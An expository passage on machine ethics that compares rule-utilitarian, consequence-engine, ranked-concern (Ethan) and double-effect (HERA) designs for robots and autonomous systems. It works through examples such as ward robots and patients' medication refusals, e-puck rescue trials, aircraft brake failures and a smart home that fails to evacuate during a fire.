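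When the agents aren't copies of one program, getting them to comply also does some harm. Bench-Capon illustrates this with a version of the fable of the ant and the grasshopper in which agents choose each summer whether to work or play. If they all play, they all starve in winter. A rule against playing prevents this if agents follow it, but he cites simulations in which such norms collapse unless violations are punished. In his example, the punishment is to refuse food to an agent that played, which kills it. The designer has to include harms like this in EU(R).

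The choice of utility measure can determine the result. Harsanyi defines a society's utility in terms of the preferences its members would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. He excludes malicious preferences, such as those based on sadism or envy. In the medication example, a refusal is only the patient's expressed preference. The gain of 20 assumes that 50 of the patients would want the drug if they were thinking clearly, which is hard for a doctor to establish and harder for a robot.

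Harsanyi also gives some value to free choice itself. He argues that many people would give up some economic and cultural achievement to avoid moral standards that regulated every minute of their lives. He is concerned with the person who has to follow the standards, but patients presumably value making their own decisions too. If each override harms the patient by 5 units for this reason, the 135 overrides lose 675 units and gain 610, so they fail even the case-by-case test.

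Finally, somebody has to estimate the numbers, and small errors can change which rule is chosen. If the designer thinks the loss of trust is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1, the expected loss is 0.6 and overriding flagged refusals scores 10 higher. A slightly more pessimistic estimate reverses the result. The module doesn't recalculate in use, so a bad estimate leads to the same mistake on every ward until somebody repeats the first step. It therefore makes sense to store the break-even value with the rule and review the rule if patient surveys suggest that the loss of trust has crossed that value.

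### The collapse objection

According to a famous objection, rule utilitarianism collapses into act utilitarianism once its supporters choose their rules carefully enough. The American philosopher David Lyons is the critic most associated with it, through a book of 1965. Sowden gives a version that he credits mainly to J. L. Mackie and T. L. S. Sprigge:

1. Suppose that some act would maximise utility, but a rule forbids it because acts of that type usually do harm.
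2. There must be some feature, D, that makes this act different from the harmful ones.
3. Replace the rule with one that forbids acts of that type except when they have feature D.
4. The new rule still prevents the harmful acts and also allows the beneficial one. It therefore has higher utility, and a rule utilitarian must adopt it.

If the designer repeats this for every such act, the rules end up permitting everything that act utilitarianism recommends.

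The weak point is step 4, which assumes that an exception has no effects beyond those of the acts it allows. In the medication example, the exception "unless the robot has flagged the refusal" allows acts worth 610, but patients' knowledge of it leads to a loss of 1,000. Harsanyi's reply to the objection relies on such effects. He assumes that everybody knows the rules, and he asks how each proposed exception would change people's expectations and incentives if they knew about it. Designers can use the same test and include an exception only if its benefits outweigh any harm from people knowing about it.

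Sowden accepts that the voting example shows a real difference between the two theories, but he isn't satisfied with the reply about expectations. He considers a sheriff who could maximise utility by sentencing an innocent man. If the sheriff knows that nobody can discover his strategy, making an exception for this case won't reduce public confidence, so under rule utilitarianism he should make it. Sowden adds that even a publicly known exception would alarm hardly anyone if it applied in only one case in 100,000.

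Secrecy is a bigger problem for software than for sheriffs. Harsanyi assumes that people know the rules, partly because he thinks anyone could in principle calculate the best ones. Hospital patients can't do this, and a manufacturer may keep its rules confidential. A designer who wants to rely on Harsanyi's reply should publish the rules and evaluate every exception as if the patients had read it.

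Rare exceptions also come up regularly in a large fleet. If robots handle a million refusals a year, an exception that applies once in 100,000 cases applies ten times a year. If the robots also detect its conditions by mistake in one case in 1,000, they will make about 1,000 wrongful overrides a year alongside the ten justified ones. Poor detection would mislead an act-utilitarian module as well, so this problem doesn't distinguish the two theories, but it is a good practical reason to leave such exceptions out.

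Brad Hooker, a prominent defender of rule consequentialism, replies to the collapse objection by arguing that the effort of getting people to accept a code counts against it. People find it hard to learn a code with hundreds of exceptions, so the best code is fairly simple and doesn't match act utilitarianism case by case. This reply is weaker for robots, since a longer file is almost as easy to copy as a short one. But nurses have to predict what the robot will do and engineers have to verify the rules, and every extra exception makes both harder.

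### The rule-worship objection

If the collapse doesn't happen, the best rule can sometimes forbid an act that would do more good. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued that a utilitarian who keeps the rule anyway is guilty of rule worship. If good consequences are the only reason for having the rule, it seems irrational to follow it when doing so makes things worse.

Act utilitarians like Smart also use rules, but only as rules of thumb. Sowden gives two reasons for this: people often can't work out the consequences of an act, and the effort of doing so can outweigh the benefit. When somebody can easily see that breaking the rule would do more good, they should break it. Both reasons are weaker for a fast computer. Bench-Capon thinks that an agent with a suitable utility function would probably be better than a person at identifying consequences, as chess programs are. He adds that this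 depends on a complete and reliable model of the situation, which is available in chess but not in most other situations.

The argument from trust still holds if computers get faster. Patients can't rely on a rule that the robot keeps only when its own estimates favour keeping it. A program also can't make a single exception to a rule, because code that overrides the refusal of the patient in bed 4 will override every other refusal with the same inputs, on every robot that runs it. In effect, the manufacturer has installed a different rule, with all its consequences.

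Hooker replies to Smart differently. He defends rule consequentialism by arguing that it fits people's considered moral convictions better than its rivals do, rather than basing it on a duty to maximise the good. Somebody who accepts it for that reason can consistently follow a rule even when breaking it would do somewhat more good. Sowden thinks that a theory whose rules don't rest on utilitarian grounds hardly deserves to be called utilitarian. That matters little to a hospital, which needs rules that work.

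The replies to Smart suggest that designers should write exceptions in advance, after comparing the rule with and without them, rather than let the agent make up its own in use. But designers can't foresee every case. Bench-Capon points out that lawmakers can't either, which is why laws contain vague phrases like "reasonable cause" and leave judges some discretion. He also thinks that a truly ethical agent must be able to consider breaking a rule, which an agent with hard-wired obedience can't do.

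One solution is an emergency clause. Hooker's ideal code includes a duty to prevent disasters, which can override the other rules. A ward robot might be allowed to override a refusal when the patient will otherwise die within minutes and no staff member can get there. But with such a clause, the module must again rely on forecasts in the second step, and the lower the threshold for an emergency, the closer it comes to judging case by case. In less urgent cases, it seems better for the robot to follow the rule, alert a person and record the case, so that the designer can consider a new exception when the rules are next chosen.

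### Encoding the rules

Once the designer has chosen a rule, a program can store it like any other prohibition. Bringsjord and colleagues leave the choice of ethical code to people and allow codes that mix approaches. For example, a hospital could use a utilitarian approach for painkiller doses and a duty-based one for mercy killing.

Bench-Capon's design for the ant and the grasshopper follows the two steps fairly closely. A diagram of the whole community shows that everybody playing leads to disaster, so the designer adopts a rule against playing, then removes "play" from each agent's own diagram of available actions. Software known as electronic institutions, including an early one based on Barcelona's fish market, also offers agents only the moves the rules allow. But an agent built this way has no representation of what breaking the rule would mean, so it can't consider an exception.

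Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, keep more of the reasoning in the program. They use answer set programming, in which the programmer writes logical rules and a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy them. Four models divide the work:

- The action model simulates what happens after each action. It includes automatic events, which occur whenever their preconditions are true.
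- The causal model traces which events and facts are consequences of which others.
- The model of the Good labels events as good or bad and gives them weights. An event that affects five people counts five times as much as one that affects one person.
- The model of the Right uses these results to decide which actions are permissible, under one or more ethical theories.

In the medication example, the model of the Good could include a right to refuse treatment. Overriding a refusal would then count as bad in relation to that right, because it involves a patient and negates the right. This assesses a single event, but rule utilitarianism also requires a value for the general practice of overriding refusals, including the trust lost by patients whom no robot ever overrides.

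A designer could include that value in the framework in two ways. The simpler way is to do the calculation elsewhere and enter "never override" as a duty, so the program doesn't need a model of the Good. Berreby and colleagues criticise earlier programs for this kind of shortcut, because the program only repeats the programmer's moral verdict. The other way is to run a separate simulation for each rival rule, with an automatic event that lowers patients' trust when overriding becomes common, and to permit only actions that comply with the rule that scores best. An engineer could then inspect the reasoning and change the assumptions, but the program would need a reliable model of how patients' trust responds to the robots' behaviour, which is what the hospital is least likely to know.

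## Predicting outcomes and choosing the least bad behaviour

A robot can often forecast where a walking person will be in ten seconds, but it is very unlikely to be able to forecast how patients' trust in a hospital will change. Short-term forecasts let a module compare the robot's options just before the robot acts, which matters most when every option does some harm. Dennis and colleagues have worked on two systems that make this comparison. One is a consequence engine that scores outcomes by severity. The other is Ethan, a programming language for BDI agents, in which the agent compares plans by the rules each one risks breaking.

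### A person walking towards a hole

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) explains the consequence engine with an example. A robot and a woman are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot can go ahead and to the left, straight ahead, ahead and to the right, or stand still. The engine simulates each action and scores the severity of the outcome for both the robot and the woman: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

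| Robot's action | Severity for the human | Severity for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 10 | 0 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 10 | 0 |

Under the proposed rule, if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the least bad outcome for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right, so that it bumps into the woman before she reaches the hole.

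Dennis and colleagues turned this into a filter that works for any list of parties in order of priority. Let A be the set of available actions. For an action a and a type of party h, such as "human", define

S(h, a) = the sum of the severities of all outcomes predicted for h if the robot takes a

best(h, A) = {a ∈ A : S(h, a) ≤ S(h, a′) for every a′ ∈ A}

The function best(h, A) keeps only the actions in A that are least bad for h. The engine applies this filter for the party with the highest priority, then filters the remaining actions for the next party, and so on. If humans have priority over robots, the result is best(robot, best(human, A)).

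In the example, the lowest total for the human is 4, so the first pass keeps only "ahead right" and the second pass changes nothing. If the woman were nowhere near the hole, every action would score 0 for her. The second pass would then discard the action that takes the robot into the hole, and the robot's ordinary controller would choose whichever remaining action brought it closest to its destination. If robots were ranked ahead of humans, the first pass would keep "ahead left" and "stand still", and the woman would fall in.

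The filter applies its priorities strictly, so no benefit to the robot can outweigh even a trivial harm to a human. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that this is too simple. It may be acceptable for a robot to come too close to somebody if this saves the robot from destruction, but their language can't express such an exception.

Adding up severities causes a different problem when several humans are present. With the severities above, bumping into three people scores 12 and letting one person fall scores 10, so the engine would let someone fall into the hole to avoid bumping into three others. Raising the severity of a fall to 100 doesn't solve this, because the engine would still let someone fall to avoid bumping into 26 people. A designer who thinks that no number of bumps is as bad as a fall should have the engine compare actions by the number of falls first and use collisions only to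 break ties.

### The e-puck trials

Winfield and colleagues tested a consequence engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres and contained a virtual hole, a square with 60-centimetre sides. One e-puck, called A after Asimov, had the engine. The others stood in for humans. They drove straight ahead and swerved to avoid obstacles, but couldn't sense the hole. A tracking system supplied A with the other robots' positions, and a laptop ran the simulations. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in the half second between decisions it could cover 300 seconds of movement, enough to test 30 actions for ten seconds each.

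On its own, A always avoided the hole. When one human was heading for the hole, A got in its way and made it swerve in every run. The experimenters then added a second human, just as far from the hole as the first, and did 33 runs. A saved one human in 16 runs and both in 3. In the other 14, both humans fell in.

Winfield reported in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) that A had enough time to save one human in those 14 runs. The videos showed A "dithering" between the two humans, starting towards one and then turning towards the other, and it lost so much time that it reached neither. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, explains that A could change its decision every half second. The two humans were in almost equal danger, so a slight movement could reverse the choice.

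Chance explains most of the successes too. The robots never started from exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, and in some runs the engine detected the danger to one human first, which gave A a clear choice. The three double rescues happened when A finished the first rescue quickly enough to reach the second human.

Making A decide less often wouldn't help much, because the frequent decisions also correct its forecasts. The engine uses the same kind of straight-line forecast as the Nao's module. The forecast is never quite right, but each new one starts from the human's latest position, and the error shrinks as A gets closer. A better solution would be for A to keep updating its forecasts but continue a rescue once it has begun, unless the rescue becomes impossible.

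Winfield and colleagues left out any rule for choosing between the humans because they thought ethics, not engineering, should determine it. This is reasonable for a rule that ranks one person above another. But a rule that requires the robot to finish what it has started doesn't rank anybody, and almost any such rule would have been better than letting both humans fall in, which happened 14 times.

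These results are early, and the experimenters designed the situation to be evenly balanced, so the 58% is weak evidence of how often such a robot would save somebody elsewhere. The experiment also didn't test the filter, because the e-pucks chose actions by a weighted sum, in which one term drew A towards its destination and a stronger one drew it towards a human in danger. The filter would have had the same difficulty, since whichever human A saves, one has a collision and the other falls, for a total of 14. Dennis and colleagues break ties by distance to the robot's destination, so with the filter A would tend to rescue whichever human was on its way.

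### Ranked concerns in Ethan

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, designed Ethan for unmanned aircraft. In normal flight, the agent uses plans that a programmer has written and engineers have checked against the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules of aviation. It reasons about ethics only when none of these plans applies or when the one it has tried isn't working. It then asks a separate planner for new plans. The planner lists the ethical concerns that each plan risks violating, and the agent chooses the most ethical plan available.

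A concern is a rule such as "do not harm people", and whether an action breaks it depends on the context. An aircraft that moves ten metres to the left may hurt somebody when it is on the ground but is probably harmless in the air. The designer therefore replaces each general concern with concrete ones for each phase of flight, such as "do not collide with people" for an aircraft lining up on a runway.

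Every concern is a soft constraint, and the ethical policy ranks concerns by how bad it is to break them, with higher numbers for worse violations. Dennis and colleagues compare the concerns to contrary-to-duty rules, except that they all apply at once. Ethan avoids the contradictions of standard deontic logic because it only compares plans.

To compare two plans, the agent starts at the highest rank and counts how many concerns of that rank each plan risks breaking. If the counts differ, the plan with the lower count is more ethical. If they are the same, the agent moves down to the next rank. In symbols, let n(k, p) be the number of concerns of rank k that plan p risks breaking. Then

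p is more ethical than q if n(k, p) < n(k, q) at the highest rank k where the two counts differ.

If the counts are the same at every rank, the plans are equally ethical. The gravity of the worst violation therefore comes first, and the number of violations matters only between plans whose worst violations are equally grave.

### An aircraft without brakes

One test scenario, which came out of discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot, involves an unmanned aircraft whose brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead of it. Runway lights stand on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has wandered into the area on the right. The policy ranks four concerns: damage to the unmanned aircraft itself (rank 1), and collisions with airport hardware (2), people (3), and manned aircraft (4). The planner produces three plans.

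| Plan | Concerns at risk | Ranks | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft, airport hardware | 1, 2 | 3 |
| Turn right | Own aircraft, people | 1, 3 | 4 |
| Continue straight on | Manned aircraft | 4 | 4 |

Going straight on is the only plan that risks breaking a rank 4 concern, so it is the worst. Of the other two, only turning right risks breaking a rank 3 concern, so the aircraft turns left and probably hits some lights.

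Adding up the ranks would also favour turning left here, but it would make turning right and going straight on equally good, although the policy ranks hitting a manned aircraft as worse than hitting a person. The numbers only give an order, so their sums are meaningless. Numbering the concerns 1, 2, 3 and 10 would keep the same order but remove the tie.

Adding up ranks could have far worse results in another scenario, where the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land. Landing in a field with power lines risks breaking concerns of rank 4, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 10. Landing in a field with people in it risks breaking concerns of rank 5 and 2, which add up to 7. A program that compared sums would prefer the field with people. Ethan prefers the field with power lines, because the gravest concern there has rank 4 instead of 5. The full scenario by Dennis and colleagues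 also includes an empty public road, with concerns of rank 4 and 2, which Ethan chooses over both fields.

The direction of the numbering matters too. The program listing printed with the brake-failure case numbers its concerns the other way round, with 4 for the aircraft itself and 1 for a manned aircraft. If an engineer copied those numbers into a program that treats higher numbers as worse, the program would rate going straight on as the least bad option and send the unmanned aircraft towards the manned one. One obvious test case would reveal the mistake.

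A third scenario shows what happens when a plan fails. Another aircraft approaches head-on, and the Rules of the Air require a turn to the right. The unmanned aircraft turns right, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner now offers three plans:

- Turn left, which breaks the rule about turning right (rank 2).
- Make an emergency landing, which risks breaking a low-flying rule (2), hitting objects on the ground (3) and hitting an aircraft (4).
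- Return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft (4).

The agent turns left, and the intruder matches this turn too. Ethan doesn't repeat a plan it has already tried for the same goal, which leaves landing and returning to base. Both plans raise one concern of rank 4, but landing also raises one of rank 3, so the aircraft returns to base.

In all three scenarios, the planner was a stand-in that returned answers the programmers had written by hand. The trials therefore show that Ethan chooses sensibly when given the right lists of concerns, but they don't show that a real planner could produce such lists during an emergency.

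### Likelihoods and numbers of victims

Ethan records whether a plan risks violating a concern, but not how likely the violation is or how much harm it would do. Suppose that in the brake-failure case something blocks the way to the left. The manned aircraft has almost cleared the runway, so going straight on has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it. Turning right has a 90% chance of hitting the member of staff. Ethan turns right, because manned aircraft have a higher rank (4) than people (3).

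A planner has to consider likelihood when it lists the concerns a plan might break. Turning left must have some tiny chance of hitting a person too. If any chance were enough, almost every plan would be listed with every concern, and Ethan would treat those plans as equally ethical. Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold below which the planner leaves risks out. A risk just above the threshold then counts as much as a certainty, while one just below it is ignored.

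The designer could multiply each outcome's severity by its probability, as the designer of a rule-utilitarian module does when comparing rules. This would correct the mistake in the brake-failure case, but it requires severities that measure how much worse one outcome is than another, whereas Ethan only needs them ranked. It also requires probabilities that the planner may not be able to estimate. A simpler improvement would be to split each concern into a probable and a possible version, so that "probably hits a person" ranks above "might hit a manned aircraft".

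Ethan doesn't count victims either. A plan that endangers twenty people and a plan that endangers one each break the concern "do not collide with people" once, so Ethan rates them as equally ethical if they are otherwise alike. The consequence engine does count victims, but its sums let several minor harms outweigh a serious one. Ethan never lets minor harms outweigh a serious one, though sometimes they should. It will choose a plan that breaks every concern of rank 3 and below over one that risks breaking a single concern of rank 4, even if the designer thought rank 4 was only slightly worse than rank 3.

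The order itself can be incomplete. Ethan depends on the agent always being in one context at a time, for which the designer has written a ranking. Suppose an aircraft is landing and on fire at the same time. In the ranking for landings, hitting people is worse than hitting runway lights, and in the ranking for fires, spilling fuel is worse than hitting runway lights. Neither ranking covers both hitting people and spilling fuel, so the agent can't choose between a plan that risks one and a plan that risks the other. Dennis and colleagues recognise this problem and leave it for future work.

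### Mistaken and missing facts

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) claims that its agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". A wrong belief can therefore lead it to a harmful choice. Suppose that the woman walking towards the hole has seen it and is about to stop. The true severity for her is then 0 for three of the robot's actions and 4 for the collision. The engine predicts that she will walk on, so it chooses the collision.

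Bremner and colleagues' engine similarly assumes that a human is always heading for one of the objects in the arena and doesn't know which objects are dangerous. But it allows for some error. When two ways of intercepting a human are equally good under Asimov's laws and the human is still far from danger, the robot chooses the one that lets it wait longer at the meeting point, in case the human arrives earlier than predicted. When the human is close to danger, it chooses the shorter walk, because walking further makes a fall more likely.

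Forecasts can also stop too soon. The consequence engine considers one action at a time, so an action can look harmless and still lead to a position from which every further action hurts somebody. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) extend ethical judgement from single actions to whole plans and study how much computation this takes. The e-puck's simulation time is already limited. If the engine looked 20 seconds ahead instead of 10, it could test only 15 actions between decisions instead of 30.

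Omissions have a more systematic effect, because they make a plan look better than it is. If the planner lacks the information that turning left would take the aircraft through a fuel store, or if nobody put fuel stores on the list of concerns, the plan will have fewer concerns attached than it should. Ethan ranks a plan with no concerns above every plan that has any, so it tends to favour the plans whose side effects the planner has the least information about. One remedy is to have the planner report which concerns it has checked, and to treat an unchecked concern as one that the plan may break.

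A program can make the wrong choice from accurate facts if its designer divides them up badly. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart-home program that would not evacuate people from a fire at night. The designers had assigned −1 to the lights being on, because lights use electricity, and +10 to people being safe. With the lights on, people could see to leave and be safe, for a total of +9. But the program followed the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. It classed the lights being on as bad and as a means to the evacuation, so it ruled the evacuation out.

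The designers could prevent this by giving the lights a value of 0 and listing the use of electricity as a separate effect of the lights being on. Using electricity doesn't help anyone see, so it is no longer a means to anything. The team that built the program couldn't agree on a solution, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards this one. They argue that many people would have approved the original description without noticing the problem, so approval from the people affected doesn't replace testing.

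### A correct rule and an incomplete picture

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, the roboticist Briggs imagines a robot with only one rule: it must not knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The operator orders it to knock down a red tower that belongs to somebody else, and it refuses. The operator then steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight. The robot obeys and knocks the tower down, because nobody has told it that driving into a tower will knock it down.

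A programmer can add that fact, but the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might topple onto it. Each new ability, such as throwing things, requires more facts. Even with all of them, the robot could spend so long working through the implications that it never acted. It has to determine which consequences matter without examining all of them, which philosophers call the frame problem.

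A consequence engine partly solves this, because a good simulator would show the tower falling without a separate rule for each way of knocking it over. But the simulator contains only what somebody put into it. The e-puck's simulator had a fixed model of the arena, so A couldn't respond if the arena changed. A simulation also can't show who owns the red tower.

The robot has to get facts like ownership from people, who can be wrong or lie. In Briggs's story, the operator tells the robot that its sensor is broken and the red tower is really green. The robot accepts this and knocks the tower down. The programmers make it rely on its sensors over its operator, so the operator says that the owner has given the tower away, which no sensor can disprove. The programmers then make the robot disregard everything an operator says after giving a forbidden order. This stops the liar, but the robot also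 ignores explanations from honest users who mix up two towers.

Briggs suggests the robot should state the consequence ("if I go straight, I will knock down the red tower") and see whether the operator still wants it to go ahead. This is a good way to catch honest mistakes, but it doesn't stop a liar, and Briggs admits it is hard to judge people's honesty from their own statements. When the harm would be serious, it seems safer to check the operator's claim against a source the operator can't change, such as a register of who owns which tower.

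### Gathering the facts in time

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reviews Arkin's governor, the consequence engines, Ethan and a few similar systems. In the published tests, each system either had a very simple way of establishing the facts or was given them. Dennis and Fisher regard how a system establishes the facts as one of the least explored parts of the subject.

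Dennis and Fisher point out that different concerns need different kinds of evidence. A simulator can predict a collision, but it can't determine whether a care robot would undermine a patient's independence by reminding them about medicine again. Simulating the flow of information might reveal privacy risks on a social network, but probably not among a few relatives and nurses. They therefore propose a separate component for each concern. Each one assesses the options in its own way and passes its findings to an "arbiter", which compares them. Dennis and Fisher don't claim that this design solves the problems they list, and they had not yet built it.

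The arbiter also has to be fast enough for its task. A robot beside a hole has a fraction of a second, whereas a program that advises a committee may have minutes. A combined score is quick to compute but hard to explain. Dennis and Fisher think that people will put up with a satnav that chooses strange routes without explanation, but not with a machine that invades their privacy and can't give a reason. An engineer can see from Ethan's lists that, after the brake failure, the aircraft hit the runway lights because the other plans endangered a person or a manned aircraft.

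A robot can learn some facts only by asking people. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a robot in a smoker's home. People are entitled to smoke in their own homes, but society also tries to make sure they know the risks. The robot might therefore ask whether the smoker knows the risks and, if the answer is yes, leave them alone from then on. A module that only compares the options on its list would find this out only if asking were one of those options.

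## Testing an action against duties and utilities together

Ethan compares plans by the duties they risk breaking, and the consequence engine compares actions by the harm they do. Many designers want one module to use both duties and utilities. The two can give conflicting results for the same action, so the module needs a way to combine them. It can use duties to rule out options and utility to choose among the rest, allow a duty to be overridden when the stakes are high enough, or apply a single principle that tests the action against both.

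### Duties first, then utility

If A is the set of available actions and U(a) is the total utility of action a, a module that puts duties first chooses

the a in D with the highest U(a), where D = {a ∈ A : a breaks no duty}

Arkin's governor follows this order, applying its prohibitions before it looks for the least damaging strike. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021) looks for the best behaviour that meets a set of moral requirements and tests the approach in simulated driving. In a user study, planning and robotics experts made fewer mistakes and worked faster with this approach than when they changed the agent's decision model directly.

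In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues use the same order in one version of Juno, a BDI agent that runs a simulated smart home. The duty is Immanuel Kant's rule never to use a person merely as a means. Juno counts a person as a means if a consequence needed to reach its goal affects them, for better or worse. It counts them as an end if one of the action's goals benefits them. An action passes if everyone who is a means is also an end.

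This duty can only rule actions out. On an evening when the children are quiet, it permits both evacuating the house and turning on the lights. Juno therefore passes the remaining options to a utilitarian reasoner, which chooses to turn on the lights.

The drawback of this order is that even a minor duty outweighs any benefit. A ward robot with a rule against entering the staff room would stay outside even if a nurse lay unconscious inside.

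### Letting a duty give way

A designer can avoid this by giving each duty a threshold, t. The agent may break the duty by doing a only if

U(a) − U(b) > t

where b is the best available action that keeps the duty. Philosophers call this view threshold deontology. If t is 0, the duty makes no difference and the module is act-utilitarian. If t is infinite, the duty is a hard constraint. Suppose the rule about the staff room has a threshold of 5 and the rule against giving medicine that isn't on the chart has a threshold of 500. If helping the nurse is worth 200, the robot may enter the room but may not give her an uncharted drug.

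Someone has to justify a threshold of 500 rather than 400, and the thresholds must be on the same scale as the utilities. The module also depends on its forecasts, as it does with Hooker's duty to prevent disasters. An operator can therefore get the robot to break a rule by giving it information that makes the predicted stakes high enough.

Bentzen (2016), in *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, proposes a coarser version, in which the whole principle changes with the context. Autonomous vehicles and many rescue robots would have to improve the situation for most people without making it worse for anyone. Military robots, and robots in disasters where many lives are at stake, could follow the less strict principle of double effect, or in very remote cases simple utilitarianism. Bentzen acknowledges that it is hard to find precise criteria for telling these contexts apart.

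### The principle of double effect

The principle of double effect comes from Catholic theology and applies to actions with both good and bad effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, later versions all distinguish between causing grave harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end and causing it as a means to that end. For example, a doctor may give a dying patient morphine for pain, knowing it could shorten the patient's life, but may not kill the patient to end the pain.

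Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, turned the principle into five conditions that a program can check. HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that can also apply other principles, and Juno is built around it. Bringsjord's group has written a version of double effect for theorem provers. In HERA, an action is permissible if it meets all five conditions:

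1. The action itself is good or neutral: u(a) ≥ 0.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence: u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended consequence c.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence: u(c) > 0 for some intended c.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one: no c with u(c) < 0 causes a c′ with u(c′) > 0.
5. The consequences that the action causes are good on balance: their utilities add up to more than 0.

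The first condition judges the act regardless of its effects, as a duty does. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) describes the fifth as a weaker version of utilitarianism. It is weaker because the action only has to do more good than harm, even if another action would do better. If several actions pass, the module still needs a way to choose among them.

To check the conditions, the program needs a causal model of the situation. In Juno's version, the designer supplies:

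- the actions available to the agent
- background facts, such as whether there is a fire
- the possible consequences, each of which is either true or false
- one mechanism for each consequence, which determines whether it is true from the actions, the background facts and other consequences, without going round in a circle
- a utility for each action and consequence
- the intended consequences of each action

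Under the program's "but-for" test, one fact causes another if both are true and the second would have been false if the first had been false. To check this, the program sets the first fact to false, ignores the mechanism that normally determines it, and recalculates everything that depends on it.

In Lindner and colleagues' example, a robot looks after the elderly Mr Smith. To get him to exercise, it falsely tells him that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't. The lie gives him a false belief (−1), which motivates him to exercise, and he becomes healthy (+5). The robot intends only his health, and the total utility is +4. But when the program tests what would happen if Mr Smith didn't hold the false belief, he doesn't exercise and isn't healthy. The false belief is therefore a means to his health, and the lie fails condition 4. HERA records which condition failed, so a robot can explain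 that lying would use a bad means.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher blame condition 4 for their smart home's refusal to evacuate people from a fire at night. Their published listing, a simplified version of the program, has four mechanisms:

- The lights are on if the house turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave if the house attempts an evacuation and they can see.
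- People are safe if they leave or there is no danger in the house.

The listing gives a utility of −1 for the lights being on and +10 for people being safe. It gives no other utilities, so the rest presumably count as 0. The intended consequence of turning on the lights is that the lights are on, and the intended consequence of attempting an evacuation is that people leave.

The example needs a mechanism that connects the fire to danger in the house, but the listing doesn't have one. Dennis's (2023) slides on the same example, *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, include one. Suppose that mechanism is added and, during a fire at night, the house considers combining two actions, turning on the lights and attempting an evacuation.

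| HERA's condition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The action isn't bad | Both parts of the action have utility 0 | Pass |
| 2. No bad consequence is intended | The house intends the lights to be on (−1) | Fail |
| 3. Some good consequence is intended | Lights on is −1 and people leaving is 0 | Fail |
| 4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one | Without the lights (−1), nobody can see, leave or be safe (+10) | Fail |
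| 5. The total is positive | −1 + 10 = 9 | Pass |

Dennis and Fisher discuss only the failure of condition 4. The failure of condition 3 is just as serious, because it would also stop the house from evacuating people in daylight, when it doesn't need the lights. The only intended consequence would then be people leaving, which has a utility of 0.

Another problem is that the slides assign a utility of −1 to people leaving. People reach safety by leaving, so leaving becomes a bad means, and condition 4 also rules out an evacuation in daylight. Dennis and colleagues avoided this in their earlier smart home by setting the utility of leaving to 0 whenever there is a fire.

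The mistakes about intentions are easy to correct. Dennis and colleagues found that users had difficulty specifying the goals of each action, so Juno's Kantian version works them out from a list of goals for the whole system. Any consequence of an action that is on the list counts as a goal of that action. If the house used the same method for its intentions, with "people are safe" as the only goal on the list, the evacuation would pass conditions 2 and 3. It would still fail condition 4, so Dennis and Fisher are right about the hardest problem. But if an engineer corrected only that problem in the published listing, the house would still never evacuate anyone.

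The other options also fail. Turning on the lights without an evacuation totals −1, and attempting an evacuation in the dark totals 0 because nobody can see to leave. When no action is permissible, Juno does nothing, which here leaves everyone in the burning house.

Three of Dennis and Fisher's printed formulas also differ from HERA's. Their condition 2 requires every intended consequence to have a utility above 0, although their wording allows 0. Their condition 4 forbids a bad consequence from causing even a neutral one, so the house couldn't turn on the lights at night just to let people see. Their condition 5 adds up every consequence that is true, whether or not the action caused it. If the house turned on the lights on a sunny day with no fire, it would score +9, because the total would include people being safe anyway. HERA's formula would give −1.

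### Is electricity a side effect?

Dennis and Fisher's repair moves the −1 from the lights to a separate consequence for the use of electricity, so the evacuation passes condition 4. The earlier Juno model already assigned the −1 to electricity. Condition 3 still fails until the designer also lists people's safety as an intended consequence.

The repair gives the right answer here, but a designer can use the same method to justify a lie. Suppose the designer of Mr Smith's robot replaces the false belief with two consequences. "Mr Smith believes that the robot will go to the junkyard" has a utility of 0 and motivates him to exercise. "Mr Smith is deceived" has a utility of −1 and causes nothing further. The deception is now a side effect, and the lie passes all five conditions.

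HERA's own examples depend on similar choices. In one, a boat will sink and drown all four people on board unless the crew throw the heaviest person overboard. HERA permits throwing him overboard. Lindner and colleagues explain that this doesn't count as causing his death, because he would have died anyway. But the action would pass even if he could otherwise have survived. In their model, keeping him on board sinks the boat, and his death is a separate consequence that saves nobody. The total would be +2 (−1 for his death and +3 for the other three), so the action would also satisfy condition 5.

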